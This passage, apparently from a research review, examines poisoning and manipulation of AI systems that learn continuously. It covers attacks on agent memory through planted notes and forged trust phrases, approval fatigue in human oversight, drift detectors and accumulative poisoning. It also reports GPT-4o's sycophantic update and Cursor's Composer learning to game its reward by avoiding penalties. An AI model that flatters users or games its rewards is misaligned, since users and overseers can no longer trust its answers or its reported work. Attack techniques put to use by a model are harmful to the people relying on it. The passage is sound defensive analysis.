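| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 75% | 86% |

All six models reached the same 86% because of how Motwani built the test. Each of the 15 true outside details required one exchange with the user, and there were 105 requests with a known right answer, so about 14% of them involved the user. If the same 15 details had served 1,000 requests, the share would have been 1.5%. How often the user must confirm something depends on how many outside facts the agent relies on. A company that rarely changes suppliers would soon stop noticing the confirmations, but one whose suppliers' details changed every month would have to keep confirming new ones. Motwani's simulation did not test this, because its facts never changed.

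Most of the other 14% of requests needed the user's input but did not fail. On 10% of requests, Llama proposed the untrusted value and completed the request after the user confirmed it. Sonnet and Gemini instead asked the user for the missing detail on 12% and 13% of requests, even though the right value was in memory. Confirming a value is probably less work for the user than finding it.

### Merging and expiry

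Visible labels alone hurt four of the models more than full enforcement did because the user's answers could lose their trusted status. Every five sessions, the runtime merged notes on the same topic, and with visible labels alone, a merged note took the lowest trust level of its parts. Suppose Gemini has an untrusted note of Northgate's account number and asks the user for the number before paying. The runtime stores the answer as trusted, but merging it with the earlier note makes it untrusted, so Gemini asks again.

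For Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku, 189 of 414 exchanges with the user in this condition were about a detail the user had already supplied. Under enforcement, the runtime kept trusted and untrusted notes apart, and the simulated user never had to repeat a detail. Llama was an exception. It did better with visible labels than with enforcement because it ignored the labels and used the untrusted values, which happened to be true.

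Zhan and colleagues saw a more extreme version of the merging problem when they gave every note the lowest authority of any source in its batch of conversation. This reduced unauthorised actions to 5%, but also reduced authorised ones to 5%. Taking the lowest authority is sensible for a single claim, as in the formula from Xu and colleagues, but does damage when applied to a whole batch.

Motwani's runtime also deleted untrusted notes after 20 sessions. Expiry limits how long a planted note can remain a threat, but it also deletes true information. Under enforcement, the needed detail was missing for 1% of Gemini's requests, 2% of Sonnet's and 4% of Llama's, compared with 0% for all three with no defence. Confirmed values did not expire, so a true outside fact could survive if someone needed it before it was deleted.

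Recorded sources also make it easier to clean up after an attack. At the end of each run, Motwani retracted every document that contained a planted item. With no defence, 67% to 93% of the saved planted items remained because the agent's notes did not show which document they came from, while none remained with labels. The labels covered everything the agent noted after reading an outside document in the same session, so the retraction could also have deleted true notes. Motwani did not count any such deletions.

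### Whether people read the prompts

Real people may approve far more than one bad value in ten. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

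Better evidence comes from a test of dangerous commands, summarised by the software website Hyrax. People stopped only 13.6% of the commands (143 of 1,053), and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier stopped 89%. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI systems erodes the skills people need to supervise them.

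In Motwani's simulation, when the user's chance of approving a planted value rose from 10% to 50%, the attack success rate rose from 5% to 15% for Llama and from 0% to 4% for Terra. No attacks succeeded against Sonnet, Gemini or Haiku, which never proposed an untrusted value for an action, so the user had nothing to approve. A user as careless as the people in the programming test would do worse than any user Motwani simulated.

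Prompts about payments may get more attention than prompts about code. Motwani's runtime produced at most ten prompts per 100 tasks, while *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users of programming agents who would otherwise face hundreds in a session. Some of the prompts it describes show a command but not what the command will do to the user's files. A payment prompt can show the supplier, the account number and the e-mail the number came from. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) found fewer unsafe approvals when the screen explained an action's consequences, but the sample was small and the difference uncertain.

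Showing fewer prompts won't solve the problem on its own, because people missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session. Even a clear prompt doesn't show whether the account number is right, so the user has to check it somewhere else, ideally by phoning a number that was on file before the e-mail arrived. Motwani's simulated user always knew the right answer, but a real user might copy the account number from the same fraudulent e-mail and give it to the agent. The runtime would then store the thief's account number as the user's own statement.

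Another language model could answer the prompts instead. Jiang and colleagues tested this and recorded no successful attacks, though the system lost some useful abilities. But the prompts contributed less than this result suggests, because a version that approved every prompt still let through only 0% to 10% of attacks. A second model also cannot verify Northgate's account number without an independent source, so it has the same weakness as the screens that judge text.

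Users could also share the work of checking. In a simulated community of 120 people, Jiang and colleagues let each person rely on items that enough others had already confirmed, which cut the number of confirmations by 38%. Sharing would work for a supplier's account number, which all its customers need, but not for a detail that concerns only one person. It would also fail if many customers believed the same fraudulent e-mail. A person supervising several agents must also choose which question to answer first, and *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) shows that the best choice depends on all the other questions waiting.

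### Attacks that avoid the confirmation step

Motwani's planted texts were fixed templates not designed to evade the defence, so the measured attack rates for undefended agents and for visible labels are probably too low. Rewording the texts would not help an attacker much against enforcement, because the runtime ignores wording when it assigns labels. Louck tested attackers who knew how TMA-NM worked and added forged phrases such as "[Bank-confirmed]" to their text, and none succeeded.

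An attacker could instead try to hide the connection between a note and an action. If an agent pieces together an account number from several fragments, the runtime may not recognise that the result came from untrusted text. Louck acknowledges this gap. Motwani's runtime partly closed it: while untrusted notes were in view, it refused any action that the model did not attribute to a note. That rule is safe but could block legitimate actions in a busier system. Motwani's agent also found notes by exact topic, whereas real systems search by similarity, which gives attackers more opportunities.

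Wrong labels are another weakness. A runtime that trusts everything from the user's account would label a preference planted by a "Summarize with AI" button as the user's own. PerMIT trusts only what the user types and treats pasted text as untrusted. A runtime would also have to treat a prompt prefilled by a link as untrusted.

A planted note that favours a company can bias the agent's answers even if it is correctly labelled, because recommending a company is not a consequential action and so doesn't trigger a confirmation. Louck found that planted notes still biased answers under every defence in the study, including TMA-NM, which blocks only actions. PerMIT can prevent this by hiding unconfirmed notes from the model, but then the user has to confirm outside information before the agent can use it in an answer.

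## The case for learning only in reviewed batches

Every filter described so far lets some bad input through, and each acts before anyone can see what the system would learn. Supporters of reviewed batches also want to check what the system has learned. The system stays fixed between updates, and users get a new version only if it passes review. Meta's BlenderBot 3, for example, learned in large batches rather than live.

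Testing a system after it learns from a batch can expose harm that no reviewer could see in a single item. The poison that Koh and colleagues designed got past five filters on the training data because each item looked normal. But it damaged the spam filter trained on that data so badly that a developer would have noticed by comparing the old and new versions on a few hundred known-good e-mails. Collecting input in batches also lets evidence build up. If forty drivers report the new bridge in one month, a reviewer can look at all the reports together and phone the council.

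### From collected input to a new version

A full process has six steps:

1. Collect messages, ratings and corrections with their provenance, while the running system learns nothing from them.
2. Screen the collection and have people read a sample of it.
3. Train a candidate offline, starting from a copy of the current version.
4. Test the candidate on a fixed set of questions, with minimum scores chosen in advance.
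5. Give the candidate to a small share of users and compare it with the current version (an A/B test).
6. Release it to everyone, but keep the old version so that the developer can go back to it (rollback).

The checks catch different kinds of bad input:

| Check | Tends to catch | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a sample | Obvious abuse, floods of similar messages | Plausible lies, rare items |
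| Fixed tests | Damage to abilities that the tests cover | Poison with a trigger, false claims about untested subjects |
| Small release | Faults that users notice and dislike | Rare faults, harmful behaviour that users enjoy |
| Rollback | Any new fault, once someone has found it | Faults that the old version shares |

Rare problems are hard to find by sampling. If a share p of the items is bad and a reviewer reads n of them at random, then:

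chance of seeing at least one bad item = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one item in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer who reads 500 has a 39% chance of seeing a bad one, and may not recognise it. The same calculation applies to a small release. If a fault affects one conversation in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance that it appears at least once. A fault that needs a secret trigger may not appear until the attacker uses it.

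Fixed tests also have gaps. In the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, false financial news altered a model's answers while its score on a general test hardly changed. An attacker who shifts the system slightly in each batch may pass every comparison with the previous version. The answer key also goes out of date, so a test written in March may mark a correct answer as wrong in December.

Reviewed batches suit training better than agent memory. An assistant that waited for a monthly review before remembering its user's nut allergy would be of little use. A developer can still save daily copies of the memory and restore one from before an attack.

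### How flattery passed OpenAI's checks

In April 2025 OpenAI put an update through most of these steps and still released a model that it had to withdraw four days later. The update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and told them what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that when a user jokingly proposed a soggy cereal café, ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential.

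OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score each answer on qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Suppose, to simplify, that there are only two signals:

total reward = primary signal + w × user ratings

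An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings are added to the primary signal with a weight w of 0.3, the honest answer has the higher total, 0.95 to 0.87. Raising w to 0.6 makes training favour the flattering answer, 1.14 to 1.10, even though no rating has changed and nobody has lied.

OpenAI believes that something like this happened. In what it called an early assessment, it wrote that the update's changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI suspected that the combination caused the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that OpenAI's teams found training had put too much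 weight on exchanges users liked. OpenAI did not report in either of its posts a test of the update with only the ratings signal removed, so the size of that signal's effect remains unknown.

The other kinds of filter would probably have let these ratings through. Real users gave them sincerely and had no record of bad ratings, so neither a screen for hostile input nor a check of users' histories would have caught them. Capping each person's influence would not have helped, because the preference for agreeable answers was widespread. Capping the influence of all ratings combined could have worked, but only if someone had known where to set the cap.

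OpenAI's review had four parts, and the flattery got past all of them:

- The offline tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good, and none of those that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy.
- The safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users.
- In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update liked it.
- Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results from users.

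The A/B test was a poor check because it measured almost the same thing as the new training signal. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and how much people used the model. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it during the test too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people were also more likely to come back daily to this version, which staff called HH, than to the other candidates. Only the hand testers supplied independent evidence, and the A/B test results outweighed it in the decision.

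A suitable fixed test was possible. For example, a tester could present the same bad business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the answers. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and OpenAI was already researching related problems.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

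However, the rollback did not restore a sound model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the earlier version as having "more balanced behavior", but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The April update was live for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases.

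OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for volunteers, and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. These changes address the right weakness, but they depend on a company being willing to reject a version its customers like. In October 2025, after OpenAI had released a less flattering model, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

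### Rules for systems that keep learning

Regulators have begun to write parts of this process into their rules. The maker of a medical device may need new permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which would make frequent learning impractical. An optional predetermined change control plan lets the maker get permission for specific changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) calls for a description of the changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects.

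A webinar on the previous version of this guidance, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), gives an invented example. A device highlights possible cancers in medical images, and its plan allows retraining to make it faster, provided that sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue it correctly leaves unmarked) stay above fixed levels. The maker retrains the software on new images, which makes it 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, and can release it without applying again. The maker would have to apply again to make the device work with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan didn't mention that change.

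The FDA also accepts automatic updates, though it says these are more complex and suggests setting clear limits on how far they can go. Makers must assess the combined effect of all the changes in their plans as well as the effect of each one alone, which is the comparison that mattered for GPT-4o. But a maker can plan only for changes it foresees. If a new disease makes healthy tissue look different and the right response lies outside the plan, patients have to wait for another review.

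Under the original text of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 43*, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. High-risk systems include some uses of AI in biometrics and some safety components of products. Changes in a system that continues to learn don't count as a substantial modification if the provider specified them at the first assessment and documented them.

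The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of self-learning systems to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence later input. For example, a video service might show boxing to a supposed boxing fan and then learn from the clicks. High-risk systems must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, their defences must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

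These duties are loosely defined. "As far as possible" sets no measurable limit, and it is unclear whether an unauthorised third party includes someone who abuses a rating button that the developer invited everyone to press. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also identify legal shortcomings in Article 15. An ordinary chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, so the article would not normally cover a case like GPT-4o.

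In 2026 the European Union also amended the Act to delay its requirements for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements had been due to start on August 2, 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed uses such as biometrics, and from August 2, 2028 to systems that fall under EU product-safety law. For the second group, the Commission may limit parts of Article 15 where product law already gives equal protection.

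Models on the market before these dates don't have to meet the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. This gives some makers a reason to leave an old system unchanged, even if a redesign would make it safer.

### What users lose while they wait

A fixed system falls behind fastest when people are trying to beat it. Spammers, fraudsters and malware writers can try variations until one gets past a fixed detector, then keep using it until the next update. Suppose a fraud detector catches 95% of fraud when it is released, and each month 3% of the fraud it can still catch shifts to methods it can't detect. After a year it catches 66%. If monthly retraining restored it to 95% each time, it would never fall below 92%.

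The delay also depends on the length of the review. If a developer starts a new batch every T days and needs r days to train and check it, then a report waits on average:

delay = T/2 + r

With monthly batches and a week of work on each, the average delay before the detector learns about a new scam is 22 days. A scam that reaches 1,000 customers a day would reach 22,000 of them in that time. With daily batches and two hours of work on each, it would reach fewer than 600. But a developer using daily batches has far less time to look for poisoned data, and an attacker who gets some through sees results sooner.

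The delay from review matters little for tasks that hardly change, such as reading handwritten digits. For other tasks, the developer can make urgent corrections without waiting for the next batch. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions within hours, before it replaced the model. A bank could likewise add a temporary rule against a new scam while the next version of its detector is under review. That rule would also need a check, since a hasty one could block thousands of legitimate payments.

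### Updating every few hours

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has shown that frequent updates based on ordinary use can improve a product. Its Tab model suggests what a programmer might type next and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor releases a new version, collects users' reactions and has the data ready for the next training step within 1.5 to 2 hours.

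In a simplified version of the reward they use, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore teaches the model to make a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and most of the benefit was that they saw fewer bad ones.

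Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it only if it shows no significant decline. In A/B tests, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

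So even one of the fastest firms trains in batches and tests each one before release. It disagrees with more cautious developers about how long a batch should last. Jackson and colleagues argue that short cycles make training more reliable, because the data come from the model being trained or one very close to it. With data from an older version, training can more easily push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

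Cursor's experience also shows that a filter can cause a system to learn bad behavior. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because it received no penalty for discarded examples. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. In a second case, Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor's monitoring showed the share of edits falling, and the company changed the reward.

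Both faults came from the way Cursor scored honest use, and neither post discusses deliberate attacks. Programmers are also unusually good judges of what they rate, because they can run the code and have to keep working with it. An edit that survives in a project is therefore better evidence than a thumbs-up for a pleasant reply. But a programmer may accept code with a security flaw that nobody notices for months, and a five-hour cycle would already have counted it as a success.

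### Learning from its own output

Some systems learn even faster, while they are still reading. In test-time training, a language model adjusts some of its weights after each stretch of text, which helps it retain information from long documents. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) examines what happens when the model writes the text itself. The model learns from each passage it writes, then uses its altered weights to write the next one.

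Researchers gave each model about 8,000 tokens from a real book and then had it write 105 passages of 1,024 tokens. One copy of the model kept the weight changes from each passage, while another wrote and read passages in the same way but discarded the changes. At intervals, the researchers measured how well both copies predicted real text from later in the book.

Learning from its own output made the model worse at all three sizes tested. Its loss was higher than that of the copy that discarded its changes, by 3.01 at roughly 125 million parameters, 6.00 at 760 million and 0.40 at 3 billion. An increase of 3 means that the model gives the correct next token, on average, about a twentieth of the probability that the other copy gives it. The damage was slight at first and built up over many updates, so a short test would not have shown it.

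Learning helped on eleven streams of real text, where keeping the updates lowered the loss by 0.034. The same contrast appeared in Qwen3-4B, an open model that the researchers updated with a standard training method. At one setting, learning from real text lowered its loss by 0.168, while learning from its own output raised it by 1.231.

The researchers then had a frozen copy write the passages while a separate copy learned from them. This removed more than 98% of the damage at both sizes they tested. Machine-written text was therefore fairly harmless as training material, as long as the learning did not change the text that came next. This supports holding a system fixed while collecting its output. However, batches only slow the feedback loop, because once a developer releases the new version, its answers shape the next batch.

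Outside text also interrupted the loop. When the researchers replaced 33 of the 105 passages with real ones at even intervals, about 6% of the damage remained. When they placed the same 33 passages in a few groups, about 60% remained. This may help explain why Cursor can update so often, since its users' reactions bring in outside evidence during every cycle.

Luo and colleagues also tested a rule called Settlement, which works like a very small reviewed batch. It makes each weight change provisionally and compares the model's loss L on a separate passage of real text, q, before and after:

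A = L(q; old weights) − L(q; new weights)

Settlement keeps a change only if A is at least 0. In the smallest model, it kept 22 of 936 changes during tests on self-written text, and almost none of the damage remained. On a stream of real text, it kept 89 of 113. Resetting the changed weights every eight passages also removed most of the damage but preserved only 44% of the benefit of learning from real text.

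A simpler rule, which learned from passages labelled as real and ignored those labelled as the model's own, did slightly better than settlement when the labels were accurate. It became unreliable as the researchers corrupted the labels. Settlement had a lower average loss once about 21% of the labels were wrong, and its advantage was clear from about 39%.

These are small models, and nobody was trying to deceive them. An attacker who could supply the passage used for checking might get a harmful change accepted or a good one refused. But the results suggest a fast learner can be fairly safe if it checks each change against evidence it did not produce. A bank's fraud team gets such evidence whenever customers confirm which payments were theirs. A company can't learn from users' ratings whether its chatbot flatters them, so it has to pay someone to check.

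## Can a filter tell a real change from an attack?

Suppose drivers suddenly start reporting that a bridge takes longer to cross. Either the traffic has changed or somebody is lying, and a navigation app has to handle the reports before the cause is clear. Supporters of screening hope to tell the difference from the reports themselves. Others rely on the senders' records, later reports, or a check outside the system.

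### An illustration with a moving estimate

The numbers in this example are invented. The app keeps an estimate c of the crossing time in minutes. It accepts a report x only if x is within r of the estimate, and then moves the estimate by a fraction k of the gap:

new c = c + k × (x − c), if |x − c| ≤ r

Let r be 1 minute and k be 0.1. The true time is 6 minutes, the estimate starts there, and honest drivers always report the true time exactly.

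Roadworks then raise the true time to 8 minutes overnight. Every honest report is now 2 minutes above the estimate, so the app rejects them all and the estimate stays at 6, no matter how many drivers report 8.

The app handles a gradual change better. Suppose the crossing takes v = 0.05 minutes (3 seconds) longer with each report. The estimate falls behind until each correction, k × gap, equals v. The gap then stays at v/k, or half a minute. The app keeps up as long as the gap is no larger than r, so the fastest drift it can follow is kr, or 0.1 minutes per report.

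Now suppose the true time stays at 6, but a share p = 0.2 of the reports comes from an attacker who always sends the highest time the app will accept, c + r. Hostile reports push the estimate up and honest ones pull it back. On average, the two balance at:

lasting error = p × r / (1 − p) = 0.2 × 1 / 0.8 = 0.25 minutes

The attacker can continue this for years and gain only about 15 seconds. But an attacker who controls more than half of the reports could push the error past r. The app would then reject the honest drivers' reports, and the attacker could move the estimate anywhere.

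| Acceptance distance r | Largest sudden change learned | Fastest drift followed | Lasting error from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 0.05 per report | 0.125 minutes |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 0.1 per report | 0.25 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 0.2 per report | 0.5 minutes |

Widening r increases how fast the app can adapt and how much damage the attacker can do by exactly the same proportion.

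Raising k speeds up both adaptation and the attack. If k doubles to 0.2, the attacker reaches half of the final error after about four reports instead of eight. The formula for the lasting error doesn't include k, but it gives only an average, and a large k makes the estimate jump around that average. If k were 1, two hostile reports in a row would put the estimate 2 minutes too high, and the filter would then reject every honest driver's report.

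### How far a patient attacker can get

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied this kind of learner applied to detecting malicious requests to a website. Their system keeps an average of past requests, flags any request too far from it, and updates the average as new requests arrive. The attacker wants to drag the average towards a malicious request until the system accepts that request. They assume the attacker knows the state of the system at every moment and can add traffic but can't alter anyone else's.

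Memory makes a large difference. Let n be the number of requests the system starts with, and D the distance the attacker needs to move the average, measured in acceptance distances. If the attacker sends all the new traffic, the number of hostile requests needed is at least:

n × (e^D − 1), if the system remembers everything

n × D, if it gives weight only to the equivalent of the last n requests

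With n at 1,000 and D at 5, that is about 147,000 requests in the first case and 5,000 in the second. Remembering everything looks much safer, but the accumulated data also limits the influence of legitimate new data just as strongly. Kloft and Laskov point out that keeping all past data defeats the purpose of learning continuously.

They get a better guarantee by assuming the attacker controls only a share p of the traffic. In expectation, the average then moves by at most p/(1 − p) times the acceptance distance, however long the attack lasts. This is the result from the illustration with k = 1/n.

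That proof assumes that the system goes on accepting all honest requests. A second proof drops the assumption and adds a guard. If the system starts rejecting more than a share α of honest traffic, it returns to an earlier safe state and stops learning. The limit becomes:

(p + α(1 − p)) / ((1 − p)(1 − α))

With p at 0.2 and α at 0.005, this is 0.256 instead of 0.25, so the more realistic assumption costs very little.

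The theory also matched an experiment on recorded web traffic. Kloft and Laskov calculated that an attacker would need to send between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on which of 20 exploits they wanted to get through. For an exploit predicted to need 15.2%, a simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. Sending 15% of a popular site's traffic would be expensive, but one laptop might be enough for a quiet site.

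However, these guarantees assume that the average of honest traffic stays the same. The guard can't tell a real change from an attack either, because a sudden real change also makes the system reject a lot of honest traffic. The system would then go back to its old average just when that average had become wrong. Still, a guard that stops learning can alert an administrator, which is better than silently rejecting every report about the roadworks, as the app did.

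During a real change, an attacker can make the app reject honest reports just by slowing its learning. Suppose the crossing time in the illustration rises by 0.05 minutes per report while the attacker, again with 20% of the reports, sends the lowest time the app will accept. The fastest drift the app can follow, on average, falls from kr to kr(1 − 2p), or from 0.1 to 0.06 minutes per report. If every fifth report is hostile, the app's lag peaks at about 0.94 minutes, just within the 1-minute limit. Two hostile reports in a row would then push the lag past that limit, and the app would reject every honest report from that point on.

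### What drift detectors can and can't tell

Many self-learning systems rely on a drift detector, a separate program that signals when the system should retrain. Most detectors track the system's errors or some statistic of the data and raise an alarm when it changes by more than a set amount. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, point out that false data can set off the same alarm. An attacker can fake a change while the world is stable, making the system unlearn something true. During a real change, contradictory data can slow or cancel the system's adaptation. Fake novelties can also use up data labelers' time.

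A detector can classify a change correctly without identifying its cause. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) presents a detector that distinguishes a change in the right answers from a change in the kind of questions that arrive. Only the first calls for retraining. In 40 runs on simulated streams, the detector raised no false alarms, missed no changes and classified every change correctly. But an attacker who supplies enough wrong answers also changes the relation between questions and answers in the data. Even a perfect detector of this type would classify the attack as a change in the right answers, and the system would retrain on the false ones.

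A drift alarm is not good evidence of an attack either. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of poisoning in networks of connected devices, found no clear overlap between one detector's alarms and the examples whose labels the attacker had reversed. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that nothing has changed, since Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, show that some real changes follow patterns that common detectors miss. In tests on image classifiers that learn one task after another, *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) found that detector settings with fewer false alarms also caught fewer attacks.

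Some systems deliberately learn from unusual items, which gives an attacker another way to influence what they learn. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a malware scanner whose drift detector picks out the most unusual programs for people to inspect. The scanner later trains on these programs. An attacker can submit harmless programs that all contain a certain pattern. The reviewers correctly label them harmless, and the scanner may learn that the pattern indicates safety. The attacker then adds the pattern to real malware.

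Every label in this attack is correct, so checking the labels would not expose it. But the malware still has to look ordinary enough to avoid inspection. The researchers found that some changes that fool the scanner work poorly against the drift detector, so two checks that work in different ways are harder to beat than one.

### A detector built to ignore fake changes

Korycki and Krawczyk designed a detector meant to follow real changes and ignore hostile ones. They expect a real change to become more and more visible as data arrive, while an attacker usually supplies only a small part of the stream, perhaps in bursts. The detector works as follows:

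1. A small neural network learns to compress recent examples, together with their labels, and reconstruct them.
2. For each new batch of 25 to 100 examples, the detector measures how far the reconstructions differ from the originals.
3. It calculates the trend of this error over recent batches.
4. It tests whether the earlier trend helps to predict the later one. If not, it signals a real change.

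Two additions are supposed to keep poisoned data from influencing the network. One gives extreme examples less weight during training, and the other switches off parts of the input that look corrupted.

The researchers compared it with five established detectors on 12 streams of 1 million to 9.6 million examples. In one set of tests, they reversed 5% to 25% of the labels at random. In the other, they inserted 10 to 100 false concepts, each made up of 250 examples that were consistent with each other.

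A classifier using the new detector performed best on all 12 streams under both attacks, and still did so when only 5% to 30% of the examples had labels. The false concepts did much more harm than the scattered false labels, even though 100 false concepts contain only 25,000 examples, or 2.5% of the smallest streams. Under the heaviest false-concept attacks, classifiers using the older detectors did worse than random guessing. Without the two additions, the new detector was only slightly better than the older ones.

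These are good results against interference that isn't tailored to the detector. But randomly reversed labels are much like ordinary mistakes, and the false concepts came from standard data generators. No attacker tried to imitate a real change by starting small and growing steadily. The study also judged the detectors by the classifier's accuracy, and didn't count how many real changes each one followed or how many fake ones it ignored.

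Assuming that real changes grow is also risky. A new one-way street may affect only the few drivers who live on it, and reports about it will never make up a large share of the app's data. A detector designed on the assumption that attacks are small can misclassify such a change as an attack.

### Harmless updates that prepare sudden damage

A filter could test whether learning from an item makes the system worse, as RONI does for junk mail, instead of judging how strange the item looks. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that gets around tests of immediate harm. It uses many updates that barely change the model's accuracy but prepare the model so that one more update ruins it.

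When a model takes a small training step on a batch of data, its loss on test data changes by roughly:

change in test loss ≈ −η × (∇L_test · ∇L_batch)

Here η scales the step, and each ∇L is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Normally the two directions roughly agree, so the product in brackets is positive and the test loss falls. The attacker chooses updates that keep the current test loss about the same but make the product negative. Learning from the next batch then makes the model worse, even if that batch is sound.

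The researchers first trained a model for 20,000 updates on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They then applied 1,000 hostile updates, during which accuracy barely changed. A single update on 100 clean pictures then cut accuracy from 82% to 28%. Without the hostile updates beforehand, a conventional poisoned batch cut it only from 83% to 72%.

This experiment simulated federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send in changes to its weights. The attacker had unusual powers, since it could alter those changes directly while watching the state of the model. When the attacker could alter only the pictures, the largest one-step fall was about 12 percentage points, and about 6 points when 10% of the pictures in each batch were poisoned. A member of the public who rates a chatbot's answers has far less control than either attacker.

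The experiment still shows that a model can end up badly damaged even if a filter checks the immediate effect of every update. An investigator could also blame the wrong data, because accuracy collapsed when the model was updated on a clean batch. Testing each new version before release would catch the collapse, but going back one version would not undo the 1,000 hostile updates that made it possible. The developer would have to restore a copy from before those updates.

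Limiting the size of each update helped. Under a loose limit, the prepared model fell to 28%. A limit ten times tighter left it at 70%, and one a hundred times tighter left it at 81%. Tighter limits also reduced adaptability by slowing ordinary learning.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, offer a more selective defence that runs each new item through the current model and an older copy, then measures how much their outputs differ. Poisoned data designed to exploit the current model tends to produce a larger difference than clean data. When the difference is large, the system alters the item to undo the likely manipulation before learning from it.

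In their version of the picture test, accuracy after the attack was 50.4% with no defence, 75.1% with a limit on update size and 77.3% with the new method. On clean data, the new method reached 84.7%, about the same as ordinary training. An attacker who knew about the comparison could make the poison harder to notice, but it then did much less damage.

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the method would confuse poison with a natural change. They gave the models photographs of house numbers, which are quite unlike the pictures in CIFAR-10. The difference between the new model and the older copy grew faster with the copy's age for poison than for house numbers, so the method could distinguish them.

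This is the most encouraging evidence here that an attack can leave a trace that a natural change doesn't. But the trace comes from tailoring the poisoned data to one particular model, so an attacker who just writes that a supplier has a new bank account leaves none. The house numbers were also a change in the kind of picture, while the hardest real changes are those where the correct answer to the same question changes.

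The age of the older copy also matters. With one of the three network designs tested, the poison stood out clearly only when the older copy was saved at least 28 passes through the training data before the current one. A system that has just started learning may not have a copy that old.

### When ratings alone can't settle it

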